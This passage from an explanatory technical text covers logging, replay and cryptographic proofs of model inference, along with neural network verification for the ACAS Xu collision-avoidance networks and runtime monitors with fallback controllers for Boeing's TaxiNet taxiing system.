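Uber could correct the rules without an explanation. When it resumed tests on public roads in December 2018, the system kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and raised the limit on the rate of change of deceleration to 20 m/s³. By the same rough calculation, braking under the new limit would have slowed the car by about 16 mph in 1.2 seconds. Uber kept Volvo's systems on and moved its own radars to another frequency. A second person rode in the car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

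Uber reported that the changes to braking did not increase false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, whereas before the crash it had tested at up to 45 mph, so the report is weak evidence about the problem the suppression was meant to solve.

Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Recorded inputs let engineers test a new program on an old emergency in this way. The test doesn't show why the old classifier failed or which change made the difference, since the new version contained other changes. Uber ran the test itself, and its engineers had had six months to study the crash.

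### What a replay needs

To replay the original decision, an investigator needs the old software as well as the old inputs. The lender's program from the first section logs only the applicant's number, the score and the decision. That is enough to check whether the threshold worked but not to run the model again. A log entry that allowed a replay would look more like this:

```
input      age 41, income 0.80, debt 0.50, tenure 0.40
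model      fingerprint of the weights file
wrapper    fingerprint of the program's code
settings   threshold 0.7
seed       none
output     score 0.73, approve
```

A program derives its random choices from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same choices. The lender's model makes no random choices, but a language model does when it samples its words. The language model's settings include the *temperature*, which controls how likely it is to choose a token (a word or part of a word) other than the most probable one. Its input is everything it received, including hidden instructions from the operator and any documents the wrapper added. The fingerprints only identify the weights and the code, so the operator must also keep both files.

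Even a log with all of this may not reproduce a language model's answer. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

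The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result.

The order in which numbers are added depends on how busy the server is, because it processes requests from many users together in a batch. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums by itself. With a small one, the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order of addition. The same batch would always produce the same answers, but a user can't control who else is sending requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen,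 and every later token builds on that choice.

Other measurements also show that the effect is common, though its size varies. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at temperature 0 and found distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, both older models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that responses also change with the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs). For exact replay, a log therefore also has to record the hardware and batch size, unless the server uses software whose results don't depend on the batch.

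Thinking Machines Lab made such software by rewriting the relevant operations so that each sum runs in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, added the method to it. Operators who need to replay decisions can therefore do so if they accept slower processing.

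### A log that shows tampering

A replay is worth little if someone has edited the log. In Tempe, the log came from Uber, the company under investigation. The NTSB compared Uber's record of the car's movements with data from Volvo's control modules, and the two agreed. But Volvo's safety system was off and so recorded nothing about the pedestrian, which left no second record to confirm the classifications in the timeline.

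A *hash-chained log* makes later edits detectable. It relies on a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, any change gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Three entries in the lender's log might look like this:

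```
entry 1 = "applicant 101, score 0.73, approve"
h₁ = H(entry 1)

entry 2 = "applicant 102, score 0.69, refuse" + h₁
h₂ = H(entry 2)

entry 3 = "applicant 103, score 0.81, approve" + h₂
h₃ = H(entry 3)
```

If an employee later changes "refuse" to "approve" in entry 2, the entry's fingerprint no longer matches the h₂ inside entry 3. The employee can hide the mismatch by recalculating h₂, rewriting entry 3 and recalculating h₃, which takes a moment on an ordinary computer. The rewritten chain would end in a different value, so the chain protects against the log's owner only if someone else holds a copy of the original h₃, such as an auditor who receives the latest fingerprint every night.

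The method establishes *integrity*, meaning that the entries are the ones the auditor's fingerprint covered. Neither the chain nor the auditor's copy can show that an entry was false when the program wrote it, or that the program never logged a decision.

### Proving which model answered

An intact log can still record the wrong model. A company that sells access to a large model could save money by running a smaller one, because its customers see only the text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews cryptographic proofs that address this. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the model, a short fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without requiring their release. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it from the customer's input.

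Checking the proof has to take much less work than redoing the original calculation. Most of a network's work consists of very long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* verifies these without adding up all the terms. For example, suppose a provider claims that the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy add up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The check goes as follows.

1. The provider adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The customer sees that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 9, which add up to 11.
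2. The customer picks a random x, say 4, where 2 + 7x equals 30. The provider sends g with x set to 4, which is 9 + 12y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 9 and 21, which add up to 30.
3. The customer picks a random y, say 5, where 9 + 12y equals 69, and calculates g(4, 5) directly. It is also 69, so the claim stands.

A provider who claimed 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value. The provider must then defend another false claim in the next step, and the direct calculation at the end exposes it. The method saves no work with four terms, but a sum of 2ⁿ terms needs only n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds.

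These proofs require exact arithmetic, so the rounding that makes answers vary is a problem here too. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the usual calculation with one that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version to customers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, had the same most probable next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The proof therefore covers a slightly different model from the one the developer released.

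Proofs are still slow but have become much faster. An earlier system, zkLLM, took nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, according to Xia and colleagues. Solberg proves a 4,096-token sequence through the 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. The proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. The proof for that sequence is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, enough to expose a secret model after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends the method for models whose weights are already public.

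FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, hides the weights and produces proofs of about 18.8 MB for a model with 400 billion weights. Solberg notes that each proof checks a single token by default and that the system does not check random sampling. Its successor, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), uses separate commitments for the weights and the configuration, which includes any hidden prompt. The provider can therefore change the prompt without committing to the weights again.

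Customers who accept weaker assurance can use methods that take less computation. A provider can run the model on hardware that attests to the code it executed, but customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Several providers can repeat the calculation and compare results, which works if at least one is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a run that takes 388 seconds to prove with zkLLM, but checking a path gives much weaker assurance than proving every step.

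Even a complete proof shows only that this model gave this output for this input, not that the output is correct. If Uber's classifier had produced such a proof for every row of the timeline, the NTSB would have been certain that it had classified a pedestrian as a vehicle, but would have known no more about why. Asking a language model for its reasons and logging the reply doesn't establish why it gave an output either, because the reply is another output.

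### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

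The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit model, the article states the purposes of logging but not what the logs must contain. It does not mention model versions, random seeds or protection against tampering, and the right to an explanation is in a separate article. A lender could therefore keep a log that serves these purposes but cannot be used to replay a decision.

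The Article 12 duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Cars fall under separate EU vehicle legislation, so neither date applies to a system like Uber's.

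## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of the network itself

After the harm was done, Uber's log showed how its classifier had behaved on one evening. Engineers can sometimes prove in advance how a network will behave over a range of inputs, if the network is small and they can state exactly what it must do. The standard example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

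### From one table to 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Its developers described encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, and a computer worked out which advice best reduces collisions without raising needless alerts. The result is a large table that gives each possible advisory a score in each situation.

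Seven variables describe a situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

There are five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. Weak left and weak right are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns of 3 degrees per second. The advisory with the lowest score is the best.

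A table with seven dimensions would cover ten million situations with ten values for each variable, and 1.28 billion with twenty. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put the ACAS Xu table at more than 2 GB, and slides by Pagetti (2023) put it at 4 GB. Either size is too large for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how developers trained a neural network to approximate the scores while keeping the best advisory the same. In simulation, the network performed as well as the table. To make it as fast as a table lookup, the developers split the table into subtables and trained a small network on each.

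This produced 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Wrapper code uses those two variables to pick a network, and the other five variables are the network's inputs. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and outputs five scores. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

Unlike the lender in the first section, which had no independent statement of the right score for an applicant, engineers here can check a network's advice against the table at every entry. But a network also gives advice for the infinitely many situations between entries. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of those tests had failed, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate below two in a million for similar encounters, but the tests could not show that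 the system never gives a bad advisory.

### How a proof works

A property of a network consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. For example, the region might contain every situation in which the intruder is directly ahead, within stated limits on distance and speed, and the condition might be that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. A *verifier* is a program that searches for a counterexample, which is an input inside the region whose output breaks the condition. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

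The difficulty comes from the hidden units, which apply the same *rectified linear unit* function as those in the lender's model, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If we know which ReLUs have a positive input, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives the simplified formula layer by layer. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and non-positive inputs, or about 10⁹⁰, so no verifier can try them all.

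A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers get around this. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that y is at most 1.5:

```
y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
```

*Bound propagation* carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. The simplest version uses intervals:

```
x₁ − x₂       lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]
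x₁ + x₂ − 1   lies in [−1, 1], so its ReLU lies in [0, 1]
y             lies in [0, 2]
```

The upper bound of 2 on y is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first term reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1, but intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x₂.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases according to the sign of the sum inside each ReLU.

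| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | y becomes | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Positive | Zero or negative | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Zero or negative | Positive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y is never more than 1, and the property holds. This bound can't be lowered, because y equals 1 whenever x₁ is 1.

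Another remedy is to use better bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

```
y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5
```

Here x₂ cancels out, and the property follows without splitting, though with zero margin. The best current verifiers combine the two remedies in a method called *branch and bound*. They compute linear bounds, and if these are too loose, they split on one ReLU and compute new bounds for each half. They drop every branch where the bounds prove the property and keep splitting the rest.

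These bounds are safe because they enclose every output the network can produce. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the whole enclosure meets the condition, so does the network. But the network can meet the condition even when the enclosure doesn't, as when the interval bound of 2 failed to prove a true property. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Designers of verifiers for large networks therefore usually accept that their tools will sometimes give no answer.

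### The first proofs

Before 2017, verifiers built for neural networks could handle about 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex could handle the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy linear constraints. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It corrects these violations one by one, and splits the problem into two cases only after correcting the same ReLU five times. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to determine which case applied to the rest.

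Katz and colleagues tested ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
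| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a given region | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
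| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The two failures had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this behavior was acceptable, which meant the property was wrong. Nobody had noticed the error until a verifier produced 35 counterexamples.

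Katz and colleagues also checked for *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input do not alter the advice. They tested one network in five situations. In one, they proved in about four hours that no change of up to 0.1 in any of the inputs would alter the advice. In another, a change of 0.05 was enough to alter it. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because the verifier must compare two copies of the network.

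### What verifiers handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition for verifiers that began in 2020. One benchmark tests the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Three tools settled every query within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47, so the queries that Reluplex could not settle now have answers. One of the tools, PyRAT, proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per proof. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but better bounds have also made a large difference.

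An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 weights, while the largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 queries about this network. Each query tests whether small changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph can alter its label. A proof does not cover other photographs or show that the label is right.

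How hard a network is to verify depends less on its number of weights than on how many inputs may vary, by how much, and how loose the bounds become as they pass through the layers. The competition also included two small vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models but have at most 76,000 weights. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries about them, and settled 38 of a set of 60 queries chosen partly for their difficulty.

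The verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is only as reliable as the tool that produced it, so the verifier becomes part of the trusted base. Two researchers used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to build Vibecheck in two months; it came second and gave no incorrect answers.

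On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. No other tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could easily find counterexamples, so a faulty tool that answered "proved" every time might have scored just as well. ACT may have found a better method, but we can't tell from the score. The organisers want each tool to eventually supply a proof that a separate program can check.

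Large language models are much further out of reach. FlashProve can prove which calculation took place in a model with 400 billion weights, about 3,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 has. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies guaranteed bounds to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The bounds cover attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, in the first two of the model's 12 layers, but they do not cover anything the model writes. The tests used five samples of text.

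A language model's inputs also make verification harder. A range of speeds from 100 to 200 is a simple region, but a property of a language model usually concerns prompts, which are sequences of separate tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and check its answers may have to try every prompt. To avoid this, it would need a more structured set of prompts, such as those that fit a certain grammar, and a way to analyse the model on the whole set at once.

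One of the competition's benchmarks avoids this problem by limiting verification to a much smaller network. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting numbers. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 queries about such boxes, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the classifier, so they don't show that the language model will place a new rewording inside the box. A counterexample may also be a set of numbers that no sentence produces.

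### From the network to the flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but a flight depends on a sequence of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next, so none of the properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Suppose the network that runs after "strong left" advises "strong right", and the one that runs after "strong right" advises "strong left". Both could satisfy the property of never advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, but an aircraft that followed their advisories would weave from side to side and continue towards the intruder.

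In *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, Claviere (2020) explains that a proof about the flight requires a model of the whole system, including the movement of both aircraft, and a *reachability analysis*. The verifier starts from a set of possible positions, headings and speeds. It computes every advisory the networks could give for that set, then every position the aircraft could reach before the next advisory, and repeats these steps until the encounter ends. If none of the sets includes a near mid-air collision (Claviere's diagram marks a distance of 500 feet), the networks are safe in that model.

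*Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* introduces benchmarks for this kind of proof, based on the well-known queries about single advisories. These proofs are harder because each step encloses the true set of positions in a slightly larger one, and the excess can build up until the enclosure includes collisions that could never happen. They also get harder with more dimensions, since a grid with 100 steps in each dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in five. To avoid this computation, Henzinger and colleagues wait until the system is running and check only the region it is about to enter.

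Even a successful proof depends on its model of the encounter. If the model assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the proof doesn't apply to an intruder that turns. It also doesn't apply if the sensors are less accurate than assumed, or if the aircraft follows an advisory more slowly.

### From real numbers to floating-point code

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the computer on the aircraft uses rounded, *floating-point* numbers. Rounding, which also made a language model's answers vary, can make a proven property false on that computer.

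Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a small example. Some networks use a function called SoftSign in place of the ReLU:

```
SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)
```

With real numbers, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, it can:

```
SoftSign(15)          = 0.9375
SoftSign(15.00000286) = 0.93749994
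```

The error comes from the "+ 1". It takes the second number just past 16, where the available 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The computer rounds the sum up, so it divides by slightly too much.

Manino and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rounding errors in the eighth digit can invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce. An attacker who knows about the rounding can look for inputs where it makes a difference. The risk is greatest when a proof has little margin. In the worked example, the linear bound on y is exactly the limit of 1.5, so it leaves no room for rounding. Splitting into cases showed that y is at most 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5.

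Verifiers also round their own calculations. Reluplex regularly measured its accumulated error and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The 2026 competition had to change its rules because of this problem. In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, and one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. They now require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they run the network in a fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues concede that another program might still give a different verdict in borderline cases.

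A more thorough solution is to verify the code that will actually run. Verifiers for ordinary software can model floating-point arithmetic, so Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 short C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. The researchers knew the correct verdicts in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible input. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs, an incorrect one for 3 per cent and none for the rest, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped.

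Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the benchmark. But verifiers that model a network's arithmetic correctly can still rarely handle a whole network, so engineers who want to verify a whole network usually have to use a tool that idealises the arithmetic.

### Tasks without a specification

ACAS Xu is a favourable case for verification because its inputs are a few physical quantities and engineers can define good advice. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK* that "Verification presupposes a specification". Their subject is fact-checking, which has no formal specification. They reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specified how to turn a public claim into a checkable one, or how to correct a published verdict. Fact-checking organisations also use different scales of verdicts.

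Uber's classifier had the same problem. It should obviously classify every pedestrian as a pedestrian. But to state this as a property, someone would have to define which camera, radar and lidar inputs contain a pedestrian, including one pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Such a definition would make the classifier largely unnecessary, because it could be used to identify pedestrians directly.

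This helps to explain why so many of the competition's benchmarks are about local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input must not alter its label. This requirement can be specified without defining the correct label. It is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the labels are correct, because a classifier that labels every input a vehicle also meets it.

### Keeping the table where the networks fall short

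Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combine the networks with part of the original table. Before the system goes into service, engineers divide the possible situations into zones and identify those where the networks' advice could differ from the table's in a way that might endanger the aircraft. The system stores the part of the table that covers these zones. In simplified form, the wrapper code would look like this:

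```
def advise(situation):
    if zone(situation) in proved_zones:
        return networks(situation)
    return stored_table(situation)
```

The wrapper only has to work out which zone the aircraft is in, not detect a network's mistakes. This takes a few comparisons of numbers and is easy to review. In the proved zones, the advice comes from a network that engineers have checked against the table, and in all other zones it comes from the table itself. If a verifier runs out of time on a zone, the engineers can assign that zone to the table, which uses more memory but does not make the aircraft less safe.

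The guarantee depends on more than these four lines. It also depends on the verifier, the rounding in the aircraft's computer, the sensors that report the situation, and the table. A network that faithfully copied bad advice from the table would pass the check, so the design does not establish whether the table's advice keeps aircraft apart. Engineers would have had to answer that question even without networks.

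The memory saved depends on how much of the table the system has to keep. Pagetti, who worked on the design, gives 4 GB for the full table and 3 MB for the networks. If the networks fell short in 1 per cent of the table, the stored part would take about 40 MB, or 13 times as much as the networks. At 10 per cent it would take 400 MB. The design also requires a table, which can be built for seven variables but not for the thousands of pixels in a camera image.

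## A camera network that steers an aircraft: monitors and a trusted fallback

The combined ACAS Xu design can fall back on a stored table because seven numbers are enough to describe an encounter between two aircraft. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway or taxiway, has 216,000 inputs, far too many for a table. These inputs are the red, green and blue values of a 360 × 200 pixel image from a camera on the right wing. From each image, the network estimates the *cross-track error*, which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline, and the *heading error*, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline.

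Conventional code turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024), which describes a tool for testing networks by sampling, uses this rule:

```
steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error
```

An aircraft 5 m from the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it gets a steering angle of 8.1 degrees back towards the line. Anyone can check that calculation, but the 5 m figure comes from the network, which in one version has about 100 layers and more than two million weights, according to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020).

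### Requirements in metres, inputs in pixels

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. This requirement is precise, but it concerns the aircraft's position, not the camera image. It is hard to turn into a property of the network for the same reason as with Uber's pedestrians, because a usable definition of which images show an aircraft 3 m left of the line would already perform the network's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that safety requirements concern objects, positions and changes over time, not pixels.

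Engineers can instead check the aircraft's behaviour without specifying what the network should output. A program that has another way to find the aircraft's position can enforce a limit on its distance from the centreline, whatever the network estimates.

### When to take control away

The usual design for this is the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha described in 2001. A complex, unverified controller steers the aircraft in normal conditions, and a simpler, verified one takes over before the aircraft leaves the range of safe states. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft first issued in 2017, applies this design to functions too complex for ordinary certification. Logan (2025), of the drone company Shield AI, refers to a 2021 edition.

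*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a design in which the learned controller's output counts as unassured even when its inputs are sound. A *monitor*, which is conventional software with its own certification, continuously checks whether that output can be trusted. If the check fails, a switch passes control to an assured *fallback*, which may have fewer functions and, for example, only bring the aircraft to a stop.

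The switch must hand control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe, whichever state the aircraft reaches before the next check. This rule allows for the worst commands the network could give, because it covers every reachable state.

Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline. It can drift sideways at up to 1.5 m/s, and the fallback may need up to 4 m of sideways movement to bring it under control. The monitor checks the aircraft's position every 0.5 seconds, with an error of up to 1 m.

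```
limit                                       10.00 m
less distance the fallback may need        − 4.00 m
less drift before the next check           − 0.75 m
less largest error of the monitor          − 1.00 m
switch at a measured distance of             4.25 m
```

The proof starts with a monitor measurement of less than 4.25 m, which means the true distance is less than 5.25 m and will be less than 6 m at the next check. If the new measurement is 4.25 m or more, the fallback takes over with at least 4 m to spare. If it is less than 4.25 m, the same argument applies again. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, just as the lender's rule on minors did not depend on the model's weights.

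The lender's rule compared a recorded number with 18, but this monitor has to measure the aircraft's distance from the line. If it measures badly, the proof fails even when the code runs exactly as written. If the error can really be 3 m, an aircraft measured at just under 4.25 m from the line may be 7.25 m away. By the next check it can be at 8 m, and the fallback can take it to 12 m, which is 2 m beyond the limit.

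The other numbers also depend on physical assumptions. At 5 m/s, the taxiing speed in *SAVER*'s test, an aircraft drifts sideways at 1.5 m/s when its heading is about 17 degrees off the centreline. At 35 degrees it would drift at 2.9 m/s, and the allowances for drift and for the fallback would both be too small. A real monitor therefore has to check heading as well as distance.

### The Boeing demonstration

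Collins Aerospace built a system of this kind around Boeing's taxiing software as part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Collins Aerospace lists Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute as partners. Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
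- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline in the image by conventional detection of edges and patterns. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. The system uses it when the other two are unavailable.

A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. The system uses this result to determine whether to resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

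A selector picks the distance estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow or halt. The manager considers both where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest. Slowing down can avoid an unnecessary stop on the runway, because it gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. Suppose the fallback in the example above is to brake, and the 4 m is how far the aircraft moves sideways while stopping. At half the speed, that distance falls to a quarter, or 1 m, and the drift between checks falls to 0.375 m. The system then doesn't need to switch until 7.6 m.

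The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code met them. It also used a tool called AGREE to check that the whole system would meet its requirements if each part behaved as specified. These proofs cover the logic of the switch, but not whether a sensor's stated error is correct.

The team tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These tests are good evidence that the parts work together and that the design can contain a defect in the network, but only weak evidence of how often the system would fail, since Cofer's slides show individual runs and give no rates for failures or unnecessary stops.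 The team also chose the defect, and a change in the light doesn't disturb GPS.

DARPA (2020) reported that this work and related work with Boeing by the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT could provably improve safety during ground operations. The Berkeley team looked for failures before operation rather than during it. Its tool varied the time of day and the aircraft's starting position in a flight simulator. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the line and had to come within 1.5 m of it in 10 seconds, then stay there. *SAVER* later added random noise to the images in a run that started 5 m from the line. The target was at least a 90 per cent probability of being within 1 m of the line after 100 m of taxiing, and the aircraft could not meet it.

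### Replacing the network with its error rates

A monitor limits the damage from a bad estimate, but engineers also want to know how often the network will cause trouble. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran a 24-layer version of TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions, grouped the positions into five classes and the headings into three, and counted how often the network's estimate fell into each class. These are the results for heading.

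| True heading | Estimated as left | Estimated as straight | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network recognises a left heading much better than a right one, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the reason. The network classified the distance from the line correctly for 62 per cent of the images.

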